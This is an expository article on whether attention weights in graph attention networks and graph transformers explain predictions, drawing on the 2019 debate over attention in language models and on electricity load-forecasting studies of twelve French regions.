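# Attention weights as explanations of graph neural network predictions, and their summary by principal component analysis

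## What are attention weights in a graph neural network, and what would it mean for them to explain a prediction?

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model that takes a graph as input. A graph is a set of nodes, which stand for things such as atoms, people or places, and a set of edges, which link some of the nodes. Some of these networks compute an attention weight for every edge, which is the share, between 0 and 1, that a node gives to one incoming neighbour when it combines its neighbours' messages. The weights are easy to print or draw on a map, and many people read them as an explanation, taking the model to have made a prediction because it gave a particular neighbour a large weight. Whether they are right depends on what "explanation" means, because the word covers claims of very different strength, and the definition of an attention weight settles only the weakest of them.

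### A graph of twelve regions

*A Diagnostic Protocol for GNNs in Electricity Load Forecasting* (Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues, 2026) trains and tests models that forecast the next day's electricity demand, or load, in the 12 administrative regions of France. The load data cover 2015 to 2019 and come from the network operator RTE, which publishes each region's load every half hour. Each region is a node. Its features are the numbers the model receives about it: the time of day, the weekday, holidays, the region's average temperature, cloud cover and wind, and its load over the previous 48 half-hours. The model forecasts each region's load for each of the 48 half-hours of the following day.

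The modeller has to choose the edges, because there is no ready-made demand graph and the electrical wiring accounts for only part of the way demand in one region moves with demand in another. Campagne and colleagues tried several constructions. Their spatial graph connects only the closest pairs of regions, using the strictest cutoff that doesn't split the graph into pieces. Of the 132 ordered pairs that twelve regions make, it keeps 28, which is 14 pairs counted in both directions. The graph they built from correlations between load histories keeps all 132.

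The network then works by message passing. In *GNNExplainer*, Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) divide each layer into three computations. The model first computes a message for each linked pair of nodes from their current descriptions. It then aggregates the messages each node receives from its neighbours into one. Finally, it combines that aggregate with the node's current description to produce a new description, which goes into the next layer. After one layer, a node's description contains data from its neighbours; after two, it also contains data from its neighbours' neighbours.

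Attention is used in the aggregation step. The simplest way to aggregate is a plain average, in which a region with three neighbours always gives each one a weight of one third. An attention layer instead computes the weights from the features, so they can differ between neighbours and change from one half-hour to the next.

### The GAT layer, step by step

*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard design, the graph attention network, or GAT. The vector $h_i$ (a list of numbers) describes node $i$ at the layer's input.

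The layer first multiplies every node's vector by the same matrix $W$, which training has set. This linear map turns $h_i$ into $Wh_i$.

Next it computes a raw score for each edge from a sending node $j$ to a receiving node $i$. It puts the two transformed vectors end to end (the sign $\Vert$ below), multiplies the result by a learned vector $a$ to get a single number, and passes that number through a function called LeakyReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by 0.2:

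$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(a^\top [\,Wh_i \,\Vert\, Wh_j\,]\right)$$

A softmax then turns the raw scores into shares. It exponentiates each score and divides by the total over $N_i$, the set of nodes with an edge into $i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N_i} \exp(e_{ik})}$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. With it the layer forms a weighted sum of the transformed neighbours and applies a last nonlinear function $\sigma$:

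$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N_i} \alpha_{ij}\, Wh_j\right)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $a$ to make the final predictions better. It does not reward weights for being readable.

Suppose a region has three neighbours, A, B and C, whose scores before LeakyReLU are 2, 1 and −1. LeakyReLU changes only the last, to −0.2. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 0.82, which add up to 10.93. Dividing each by this sum gives attention weights of 0.68 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.07 for C. If the transformed neighbours were single numbers, say 10, 20 and 40, the weighted sum would be 14.7. The weights depend only on the differences between the scores after LeakyReLU, so adding 5 to all three at that point would not change them.

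This example leaves out that, in the experiments of Veličković and colleagues, each node also counts as its own neighbour. If the region's score for itself is 1.5, the weights of A, B and C become 0.48, 0.18 and 0.05, and the region's own vector gets 0.29. A's weight falls by almost a third, although nothing about A, B or C has changed, because an attention weight is a share of a total that now includes the region itself.

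A layer usually runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own $W$ and $a$. Veličković and colleagues found that using several heads made training more stable. They joined the heads' outputs end to end in the inner layers and averaged them in the last one. For each input, every head in every layer produces an attention matrix with one row per receiving node and one column per sending node. Each row sums to 1, and entries are zero where the graph has no edge. For the 12 regions on the spatial graph, the matrix is 12 by 12 with 40 entries in use, 28 for the edges and 12 for the regions themselves.

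A GAT can produce too many of these attention matrices to inspect one by one. In an earlier study of the same regions, *Plugging Attention into Power Grids*, Campagne, Zehavi and colleagues (2025) used a search procedure to choose the size of each network. The GAT it chose for France had three layers with two heads each, and so produced six matrices for every input. With one input per half-hour, that makes 105,120 matrices a year. Researchers therefore use principal component analysis, which reduces a large collection of matrices to a few recurring patterns.

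### Two relatives of the GAT

A revised version, GATv2, comes from Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*. Its raw score is

$$e_{ij} = a^\top\, \mathrm{LeakyReLU}\left(W\,[\,h_i \,\Vert\, h_j\,]\right)$$

The revision applies LeakyReLU before multiplying by $a$ instead of after. The softmax and the weighted sum are unchanged. Brody and colleagues made the change because the original formula is limited in the rankings it can produce.

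Graph transformers depart further from the GAT. They borrow their attention from the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and they let every node attend to every other node, linked or not. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, write local and all-pairs attention with the same expression. The model computes a query vector $Q_i$ for the receiving node and a key vector $K_j$ for the sending node, and the score is their product:

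$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(Q_i^\top K_j)}{\sum_{k} \exp(Q_i^\top K_k)}$$

In local attention, $k$ runs over the neighbours of $i$, whereas in a graph transformer it runs over all nodes, so the 12 regions would fill all 144 entries of the table. A graph transformer may still use the graph to adjust the scores. One variant that El and colleagues tested adds to each score a bonus of one divided by the number of steps between the two nodes, which favours near nodes without excluding far ones.

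A GAT can only divide its attention among the edges of the input graph. A graph transformer also learns weights between nodes that no edge connects, so a large weight between two such nodes looks like a newly discovered relationship.

### Three claims under one word

Suppose the region above is Île-de-France, neighbour A is Normandie, and the weight is 0.68. Someone who presents this number as an explanation of tomorrow's forecast could mean three things.

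Saying that attention weights explain a prediction could mean that the layer took 68% of its mixture from Normandie's vector. This mixing claim is true by construction, because it restates the formula for the weighted sum. In their 2026 protocol, Campagne and colleagues claim only that the coefficients describe how the fitted layer combines its inputs, and they note that the coefficients do not by themselves measure predictive importance. The mixing claim also applies to only one head in one layer. From the second layer on, Normandie's vector already contains data from Normandie's own neighbours, so a 68% weight on that vector does not mean that 68% of the mixture came from Normandie's meter readings.

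They could mean that Normandie matters more to the forecast than B or C does, so that changing Normandie's data or removing its edge would move the forecast most. This is the ranking claim, and it is what most people want from an explanation. It can be tested, because the effect on the forecast can be measured separately from the weights. Campagne, Amara-Ouali and colleagues (2026) measured this effect by occlusion in *GraphToolbox*, a software package with a benchmark on the same 12 regions. They replaced one region's inputs with their average over the test year and recorded how far another region's forecast moved. In a GATv2 on the spatial graph, occluding a neighbour moved the forecast by 27 to 146 megawatts, depending on the neighbour, and occluding the region's own inputs moved it by 662. The ranking claim holds to the extent that the attention weights rank the neighbours in the same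 order as the measured effects.

Finally, they could mean that demand in Normandie and demand in Île-de-France really are connected, through weather, industry or commuters, and that the model has learned this connection. This world claim needs much more evidence than the other two, because a model may rely heavily on an edge for reasons unrelated to any physical link. For example, two regions with the same weather provide much the same information, so the model can use either in place of the other.

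Artificial data allow a direct check of the world claim, because the experimenter knows the true connections. In the 2025 study, Campagne and colleagues generated a set of time series, mixed them with a fixed coupling matrix that specifies which series influences which, and trained a GAT on a task that requires the coupling. The learned weights were stable over time but did not resemble the coupling matrix, and the researchers found no obvious transformation from one to the other.

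El and colleagues found a related result on real data. They trained graph transformers on seven datasets of scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and university web pages, treated the strongest attention weights as edges, and compared these edges with the actual citations and hyperlinks. With unrestricted all-pairs attention, the F1 score, which reaches 100% when two sets of edges are identical, stayed below 4% on every dataset, so the strong weights were a very poor guide to the actual links. This is weaker evidence than the artificial case, because the best way to classify a web page may have little to do with its hyperlinks. On the three sets of university pages, the unrestricted models were the more accurate ones.

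Researchers began moving from one claim to the next early on. Veličković and colleagues wrote that the raw scores "indicate the *importance* of node j's features to node i", and "importance" can have any of the three meanings. They were otherwise careful, suggesting that analysing the weights might help with interpretability, drawing the weights for one citation network, and leaving their proper interpretation to future work with more knowledge of the dataset. In the electricity studies, one research group became more precise over time. In 2025 it called the weights "an interpretable proxy for the flow of information across the graph", though not proof of causal influence, and by 2026 it was testing the ranking claim by deleting edges.

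### How to test an explanation

Tests of an explanation can measure its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what the model computed, or its plausibility, the degree to which it looks right to a person. A map on which neighbouring coastal regions attend to each other in winter is plausible, but it would be just as plausible if the model had not used those edges. An expert's approval of the map is therefore not evidence that it is faithful. Such approval may even mislead, since a faithful explanation of a badly trained model ought to look wrong.

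Testing an explanation requires an edge score, a single number for the importance of an edge, derived from attention or by some other method. Attention does not supply this score directly, because a network with six attention matrices has six weights for the same edge. Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* that most studies average the weights over the layers. They define the goal more strictly, in terms of faithfulness, as the contribution of an edge to the model's calculation for one particular node.

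The words "for one particular node" are there to address an objection Ying and colleagues raised in 2019, that a learned attention value is the same whichever prediction one wants to explain. The attention weight on the edge from Bretagne to Normandie has one value per head and layer. That value is the same whether one is explaining the forecast for Normandie or the forecast for Île-de-France, although the edge may be vital to the first and nearly irrelevant to the second.

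A deletion test checks the scores against the model's behaviour by removing or masking edges in order of their scores and measuring how the prediction, or its error, changes. If the scores are faithful, removing the top-ranked edges should affect the prediction more than removing the same number at random, and removing the bottom-ranked edges should affect it less. The experimenter can instead keep only the top-ranked edges. Campagne and colleagues did this with 500 low-voltage feeders in Britain, comparing the highest-ranked half, quarter and tenth of each feeder's incoming edges with the lowest-ranked and with a random draw.

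How an edge is deleted can affect how much the forecast changes. In the example with weights 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07, setting B's weight to zero leaves a total of only 0.75. Removing the edge from the graph and running the layer again makes the softmax redistribute B's share to the others, so A rises to 0.90 and C to 0.10.

The other common test checks whether an explanation finds the edges that a dataset's makers built in as the cause of the label. Ying and colleagues planted small patterns of nodes in artificial graphs, let these patterns determine the labels, and counted how many of the planted edges an explanation recovered. The correct edges are known in this test, but they are the ones that caused the label, and a model can sometimes predict the right label from other information in the graph. An explanation that faithfully reported that other information would score badly.

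### The usual comparison: GNNExplainer

Studies of attention usually compare it with GNNExplainer, the method that Ying and colleagues introduced. Given a trained model and one prediction, GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph, together with a few of the node features, that is enough to reproduce the prediction. The number of possible subgraphs grows exponentially, so instead of trying them all, the method attaches an adjustable number between 0 and 1 to each edge and multiplies the edge by it. It tunes these numbers by gradient descent to keep the model's original answer as probable as possible, which in information theory means maximising the mutual information between the prediction and the retained subgraph. Penalties keep the total small and push each number towards 0 or 1. The method then drops the edges with low values, and what remains is the explanation. *Graph Neural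 Network Explanations are Fragile*, a 2024 paper, describes a whole family of explainers that learn a mask of such numbers and keep the edges with the highest values. The learned values are edge scores, so the deletion test and the answer key apply to them just as they do to attention. GNNExplainer works on any graph neural network, with or without attention, but like a GAT, it cannot point to a relation that the graph does not contain.

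GNNExplainer solves a new optimisation problem for every prediction it explains. PGExplainer has the same objective and needs far less time per explanation (*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, 2022), but it is also a separate method that has to be run in addition to the model.

The model computes attention weights to make its prediction, so they require no extra computation and exist for every input, which in the French case means every half-hour of every year. Shin and colleagues call attention a natural baseline for this reason. Attention is also appealing because its weights are among the numbers that produced the forecast, whereas GNNExplainer's mask is fitted afterwards to a model that never used it.

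## What did the argument over attention in language models establish?

Researchers working on text had treated attention weights as explanations for years before two 2019 papers with opposing titles started an argument that graph papers still cite. The models were small by today's standards, and most were classifiers built on a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and produces a vector for each word. An attention layer combines the word vectors in a weighted sum, just as a GAT layer combines a node's neighbours, and an output layer turns the sum into a label such as "positive review".

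### Weights that disagree with other measures

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that faithful weights should agree with other measures of importance, and that replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. They trained models to classify film reviews, news articles, tweets and hospital discharge summaries, to answer questions about a text, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the models used a BiLSTM as their encoder, the part that produces the word vectors. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can carry information from the whole text. For comparison, they trained other models with a simple encoder that transforms each word separately.

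They compared attention with two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records how far the output moves. The comparison used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. These are the average values for four of the datasets:

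| Texts | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Newsgroup posts on baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Hospital records, chronic anaemia | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions on CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace admit that noise from the many unimportant words in a text could lower τ. But the same noise should have lowered the agreement between the gradient and leave-one-out, and τ between those two measures was higher than τ between attention and either of them, by more than 0.2 on average. So in recurrent models, the ranking by attention differs from the ranking by measured effect. Jain and Wallace say that how much agreement would be enough is subjective, and they don't treat either measure as the truth.

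The last column of the table matters most for graphs. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent encoder causes the problem, because each weight applies to a vector that may reflect every word, but the reader credits it to one word. The first layer of a GAT resembles the simple encoder, because the neighbours' vectors carry data from other nodes only from the second layer on. The weights of a shallow GAT should therefore track importance better than those of a deep one, but this is an analogy that the text experiments can't confirm.

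### Different weights, same prediction

To test the second property, Jain and Wallace first shuffled each text's attention weights at random. For one film review, the model had put a large weight on the word "waste" and output 0.01, which means clearly negative. Shuffling the review's weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction alone. If $\hat\alpha$ stands for the original weights and $\tilde\alpha$ for the new ones, the search for a single alternative amounts to

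$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha, \hat\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha), \hat y(\hat\alpha)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far two sets of attention weights differ, from 0 for identical sets to about 0.69 for sets that weight entirely different words. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. The tolerance ε was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the original was close to the maximum of 0.69. In the film review, it shifted the attention from "waste" to "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. The main exception was the records of patients with diabetes, which contain a few words that reveal the diagnosis. For these records, different weights did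 change the prediction.

The algebra shows why alternatives are so easy to find. In a classifier with two labels, the output layer multiplies the weighted sum by a vector θ, so the prediction is

$$\hat y = \sigma\Big(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t\Big), \qquad s_t = \theta \cdot h_t$$

The weights affect the prediction only through one number, the weighted average of the scores $s_t$. The average IMDB review has 179 words, and many sets of 179 weights produce the same weighted average. If the scores are nearly equal, every set produces nearly the same weighted average.

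This carries over to graphs, although a node with three neighbours leaves much less room for alternative weights than a long review. Take the region with neighbours A, B and C, whose values of 10, 20 and 40 and weights of 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07 gave a sum of 14.7. Weights of 0.84, 0 and 0.16 also give 14.7, and so do 0.53, 0.47 and 0. B can have almost half the weight or none, but A never drops below 0.53, so it always has the largest weight. Real node vectors have many components, which can restrict the choice further. Similar neighbours leave more room. If A, B and C all had the value 20, any weights would give 20, and neighbouring regions with the same weather may come close to this. An alternative set of weights then shows that the neighbours are interchangeable for this prediction. It refutes the claim that the forecast depended on A rather than B, but not the claim that the layer drew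 on A.

### Counting erasures until the decision changes

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested the weaker claim that a weight reflects the importance of the vector it multiplies, whatever the encoder has done to that vector beforehand. In trained classifiers with five or ten possible labels, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the remaining weights to sum to 1, and ran the output layer again. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never occurred during training.

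Erasing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, and when it didn't, the two weights tended to be close in size. This is evidence for attention as an explanation. But the effects were often tiny, even when the two weights differed by as much as 0.4. In the models that attend to whole sentences, 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, kept their label whichever of the two weights the researchers erased. This is probably partly because documents contain redundant information. A question about sport, for example, may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic, so the model can still identify it when one is erased.

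The main test erased attention weights from the top of a ranking down and counted how many had to be removed before the label changed. If another ranking changes the label with fewer erasures, the highest attention weights don't identify the smallest set of vectors the decision depends on. The test compared attention with a ranking based on the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. Attention often did better than a random order, but in all 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention at least 1.6 times as often as the reverse. Redundancy alone can't explain this gap, because both rankings were applied to the same documents.

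The encoder again made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder over words, Serrano and Smith often had to erase a large share of the attention weights before the label changed. With a convolutional encoder, which mixes each word only with the two words on either side, the label changed much sooner. With no encoder it changed sooner still, and attention then generally did as well as the gradient or better.

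Serrano and Smith's erasure experiment transfers to graphs more directly than the other 2019 experiments. Removing an edge from a GAT layer also sets one weight to zero and rescales the rest, so counting erasures is an early form of the deletion test. The convolutional encoder also resembles message passing, which mixes each node with its neighbors. But Serrano and Smith erased weights only in the last attention layer, and their models had no parallel heads. Deleting an edge from a graph removes it from every layer and head at once, so it measures the edge's importance to the whole model rather than that of any single weight.

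### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights. They argue that a trained component computes attention weights from the input, so the weights are not free parameters. Jain and Wallace had bypassed this component and picked new weights for each text separately, and nobody had shown that any trained model would produce those weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that an explanation does not have to be the only one, and that attention offers "an explanation; not *the* explanation". Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that the attention component might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

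Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran tests that took the objection into account. The simplest, the uniform-attention baseline, fixes all weights at the same value and retrains the model to measure how much performance it loses. On the diabetes records, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at best 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On one set of news articles it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. The researchers excluded both news datasets, arguing that a model that does well without attention can't test whether attention explains predictions. They also retrained the original model with eight random seeds. For patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a good deal between runs, which makes the large differences Jain and Wallace had found there less impressive.

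Their strongest test trains an adversary, a complete second model $a$ that has to imitate the predictions of the original model $b$ while attending differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\Vert\, \alpha_b)$$

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is another measure of the difference between two sets of weights, and λ controls how much that difference counts. On the film reviews, one such adversary reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with an average JSD of 0.405 between their weights. The alternatives are less extreme than those from the unconstrained search, but they still exist once the objection is addressed, and Wiegreffe and Pinter say that this should give pause to anyone looking for the one true explanation in attention.

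Finally, they froze sets of weights and used them to guide a simple model that processes each word in isolation. On the film reviews this model scored 0.863 with uniform weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, 0.905 with weights from the trained BiLSTM, and 0.700 with the adversary's. The adversary's weights did as well as the originals only on the anaemia records, where they had also stayed closer to the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that trained attention captures something real about the relation between words and labels. That seems right, but the score measures whether the weights help a different model predict the label. It shows which words are informative for the task, and the BiLSTM may still have relied on others. In the terms used for Normandie and Île-de-France, this is closer to evidence for the world claim than for the ranking claim.

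None of these tests depends on language. For a GAT, the uniform baseline replaces the learned weights with a plain average over neighbours, which requires one more training run. If accuracy falls only slightly, the task hardly needs learned attention, but the trained GAT's predictions may still depend on its weights, since a model can use uneven weights without benefiting from them. Retraining with new seeds is just as easy, and an attention map that changes with the seed describes one training run, even if it appears to show something about the regions. An adversary for a graph would have to preserve the predictions for all nodes at once, which is a stricter requirement than preserving the label of one text, although similar neighbours would again make this easier.

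### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, attribute part of the disagreement to assumptions that neither side had stated. They trace the search for alternative weights to the idea that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar, so two different explanations of one decision discredit the method. The use of a trained adversary depends more on the idea that two models with the same predictions must reason in the same way. Both ideas are open to doubt, since different computations can produce the same answer.

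Every heat map also rests on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently, which is false for graphs with similar neighbours. If Normandie and Bretagne supply the same weather information, removing either may barely change a forecast, while removing both changes it a lot. A list with one number per edge cannot represent this interaction, whether the numbers come from attention or another method.

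Jacovi and Goldberg also think both sides should have asked how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given part of the input space, rather than whether it is faithful. An explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. Attention in a load-forecasting model might, for instance, rank the neighbours well on winter evenings and badly in August. They offer no scale for measuring degrees of faithfulness and leave that as a challenge to the field. But they are firm that a method called inherently interpretable must pass the same tests as any other, so being part of the model's own computation does not exempt attention.

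The argument was still open two years later, when *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the papers that had built on it and found support for both sides, much of it specific to one task. For example, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) found that recurrent models gave significant attention to punctuation, whereas Clark and colleagues (2019) found transformer heads that consistently link verbs to their direct objects or nouns to their determiners. Bibal and colleagues count the transformer result as a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves in general, but most of the dispute concerned local explanations of single decisions. A pattern that recurs across thousands of attention matrices is also global, so it can be real and stable without showing why the model made any particular forecast.

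The review also cites a warning by Galassi and colleagues (2020) that findings about attention on images may not hold for text. Findings about text may likewise not hold for graphs. This is a particular concern because experiments on a BiLSTM do not prove anything about a GAT, and both positions of 2019 rest mainly on experiments, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out.

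*Order in the Court* (2021) credits Jain and Wallace with inspiring several attempts to make attention more faithful. It also cites Bastings and Filippova (2020), who ask why anyone should care whether attention is faithful when methods designed to measure importance already exist. For graphs, one answer is that the model already computes attention weights, which makes it worth checking them against a slower method on a sample of inputs before relying on them.

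### How papers of 2026 use the dispute

In *Ex-GraphRAG*, Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026) study systems that retrieve part of a knowledge graph, encode it with a graph neural network and pass the result to a large language model. They write that attention weights correlate poorly with the features that causally influence predictions, citing both Jain and Wallace and Wiegreffe and Pinter. They add that, by consensus, such weights are unreliable as faithful attributions. Distrusting the weights is a sensible default for someone who has to audit a medical system, but the claim is too strong as a summary of the dispute. The poor correlations came from recurrent text models, the simple encoders in the same study did much better, and Wiegreffe and Pinter wrote to defend attention against a general verdict. Kor Sade and colleagues also cite Brody and colleagues on the limited rankings of the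 original GAT, an argument that does concern graphs.

The paper's results include a rough version of the uniform baseline, in which a graph convolutional network that weights neighbours by a fixed formula replaces the GAT encoder. The system's first answer was correct for 29.7% of questions with the GAT and 29.1% with the graph convolutional network. On larger retrieved graphs, the figures were 28.2% and 29.1%. Learned attention seems to add little here, though the language model also receives the retrieved graph as text, which may hide differences between encoders.

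Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026), in *CVTA*, conclude that the attention weights in their model are faithful. The model forecasts measurements that arrive at irregular times, such as the blood values of patients in intensive care. Each variable can attend to the latest values of all the others, much as in a graph with an edge between every two nodes. Following Serrano and Smith, they set the three largest weights for each forecast to zero, rescaled the rest and measured the squared error. On a dataset with 37 variables, the error rose by 0.0417 from a normal level of about 0.0023. Setting the three smallest weights to zero changed it by about 0.00001.

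The size of the effect depends heavily on the variable. The error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996 for oxygen saturation, but only from 0.0025 to 0.0036 for the liver enzyme ALT. A graded notion of faithfulness should reflect such differences. The model's design also favours attention as an explanation, because it has a single head and embeds each variable separately before attention mixes them, much like the encoders for which the 2019 studies found the best agreement.

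However, the comparison between the largest and smallest weights is an easy test to pass. If the smallest weights are close to zero, erasing them can hardly change the sum, whatever the variables mean. Serrano and Smith had also found that large weights usually matter more than others. They had doubts because ranking by gradient often changed the decision with fewer erasures. Joshi and Hauskrecht don't compare attention with a gradient ranking or a random one. Their test shows that the three most heavily weighted variables matter together, but another three might have mattered more.

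## Why can an edge with a large weight matter little?

Even within a single attention layer, an edge with a small weight can matter more than one with a large weight. An edge's effect on the layer's output depends on its weight, the message it carries, how many other edges lead into the same node, and what messages those edges carry.

### The weight multiplies a message

The message from neighbour $j$ is its transformed vector $Wh_j$, written $m_j$ from here on. Suppose a node has two neighbours, and each message is a single number. Neighbour A has weight 0.7 and message 0.1, and neighbour B has weight 0.3 and message 2.0. The output is

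$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 2.0 = 0.07 + 0.60 = 0.67$$

A contributes 0.07 to this sum and B contributes 0.60, more than eight times as much, even though B has less than half of A's weight.

Deletion, another sensible measure of importance, ranks the edges in the opposite order. Removing A gives B the full softmax weight and raises the output to 2.0, a change of +1.33. Removing B lowers the output to 0.1, a change of −0.57. In this example, the attention weights happen to rank the edges in the same order as deletion.

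The general formula takes one line. Let $a$ be the weight of the deleted edge, $m$ its message and $o$ the output before deletion. Deletion takes $am$ out of the sum and leaves weights that add up to $1-a$, which the softmax rescales to 1. The output therefore changes by

$$\frac{o - am}{1-a} - o = \frac{a}{1-a}\,(o - m)$$

The factor $a/(1-a)$ grows very fast as the edge's weight $a$ approaches 1, but $o - m$ shrinks because the output $o$ gets closer to the edge's message $m$. If $r$ is the rescaled average of the remaining messages, then $o = am + (1-a)r$, and removing the edge changes the output by $a(r - m)$. For example, removing an edge with a weight of 0.9 and a message of 5.0 changes the output by only 0.09 if the other messages average 5.1.

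With two neighbours, deletion always ranks the edges in the same order as the attention weights, because the distance between $r$ and $m$ is the same for both edges. With three neighbours, the two rankings can differ. For example, one region's neighbours A, B and C have the values 10, 20 and 40 and the weights 0.68, 0.25 and 0.07. Deleting A changes the output by +9.9, deleting B by −1.7 and deleting C by −2.0. C has less than a third of B's weight but a larger effect, because its value is much further from those of the other neighbours.

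Contribution has its own weakness, because it depends on where zero lies on the scale of the messages. Adding 10 to both messages in the first example raises the output by 10, because the weights sum to 1, and the next step of the network can subtract it again. The effects of deletion stay at +1.33 and −0.57, but the contributions become 7.07 and 3.60, so A now ranks first. The same kind of shift is possible in real models. Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues (2023), in *Optimization and Interpretability of Graph Attention Networks for Small Sparse Graph Structures*, write out the default GATv2 layer of a widely used software library, in which every message includes a learned constant and the output includes another. Raising one constant and lowering the other, with a matching adjustment inside the score, gives a model that computes exactly the same predictions from different contributions.

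Occlusion, which replaces a neighbour's data and keeps its edge, measures something else again. New data change the neighbour's message, and they also change its score and hence its weight. For a small change in the features of a neighbour $j$ other than the node itself, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial h_j} = \alpha_{ij}\left[\,W + (m_j - o)\left(\frac{\partial e_{ij}}{\partial h_j}\right)^{\!\top}\right]$$

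The first term in the brackets is the same for every neighbour, so with that term alone, the attention weights would rank the neighbours in the same order as this measure. The second term makes the two rankings differ, and it is large when a message is far from the output and the score is sensitive to the features.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *A Statistical Characterization of Attentions in Graph Neural Networks*, compared derivatives of this kind with the attention weights of trained GATs. On three citation networks, the two had similar distributions over the neighbours. On a set of protein-interaction graphs, the distributions clearly differed, so the features must have influenced the weights substantially there.

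Real messages are vectors, so the distance between $r$ and $m$ is the length of the vector $r - m$. Later layers may amplify some directions of that difference and cancel others, so even an exact account of one layer's output is not enough to determine how far the prediction moves.

### A weight is a share of one node's total

Suppose all $d$ edges into a node have the same score $e$. Each one then has the weight

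$$\frac{\exp(e)}{d\,\exp(e)} = \frac{1}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the node's in-degree, including the node itself if it counts as its own neighbour. Scores that are close to each other give weights close to $1/d$. If no two scores at a node differ by more than $\Delta$, every weight lies between $e^{-\Delta}/d$ and $e^{\Delta}/d$ (where $e$ is now the base of the exponential), so with $\Delta = 0.1$ every weight is within about 11% of $1/d$.

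Sorting all the edges in the graph by such weights in effect sorts them by the in-degree of the nodes they enter. Both edges into a node with two neighbours have weights near 0.5, and all the edges into a node with twenty have weights near 0.05, whatever messages they carry. For one of the twenty to reach 0.5, its score would have to exceed the other nineteen by ln 19, or about 2.9. The only edge into a node has a weight of 1 even if its message is useless.

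Nearly uniform attention is common on some well-known datasets. Li and colleagues trained a GAT 100 times on Cora, a network of scientific papers linked by citations. In the first layer, the largest difference between any two weights in the same neighbourhood averaged only 0.006. The largest weight in a neighbourhood averaged 0.279, and a node's weight on itself averaged 0.275. These weights are large because most papers in Cora have few neighbours, and 0.279 is little more than the average of $1/d$, the uniform weight. Results were similar on the other two citation networks, in every head and layer.

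In the protein graphs, by contrast, the weights became more concentrated in deeper layers, and different heads concentrated on different neighbours. The datasets differed so much that a simple classifier, given only summary statistics of the attention weights, could tell which of the four a graph came from with 97.4% accuracy. Whether degree dominates a ranking therefore needs to be checked for each dataset, and comparing each weight with $1/d$ is enough to check it. Ranking each edge only against others into the same node avoids the problem, and Campagne and colleagues did this for their 500 British feeders.

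### One order of neighbours for every receiving node

A GAT score depends on both the sending and the receiving node, yet the receiving node cannot change the order in which its neighbours rank. Brody and colleagues proved this by splitting the learned vector $a$ into a part $a_1$ that multiplies the receiving node's vector and a part $a_2$ that multiplies the sending node's:

$$e_{ij} = \mathrm{LeakyReLU}(r_i + s_j), \qquad r_i = a_1^\top W h_i, \quad s_j = a_2^\top W h_j$$

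For a given receiving node $i$, $r_i$ is the same for all neighbours. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so $\alpha_{ij} > \alpha_{ik}$ exactly when $s_j > s_k$. A single list of nodes, sorted by $s_j$, therefore gives the order of the attention weights in every neighbourhood of the graph. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

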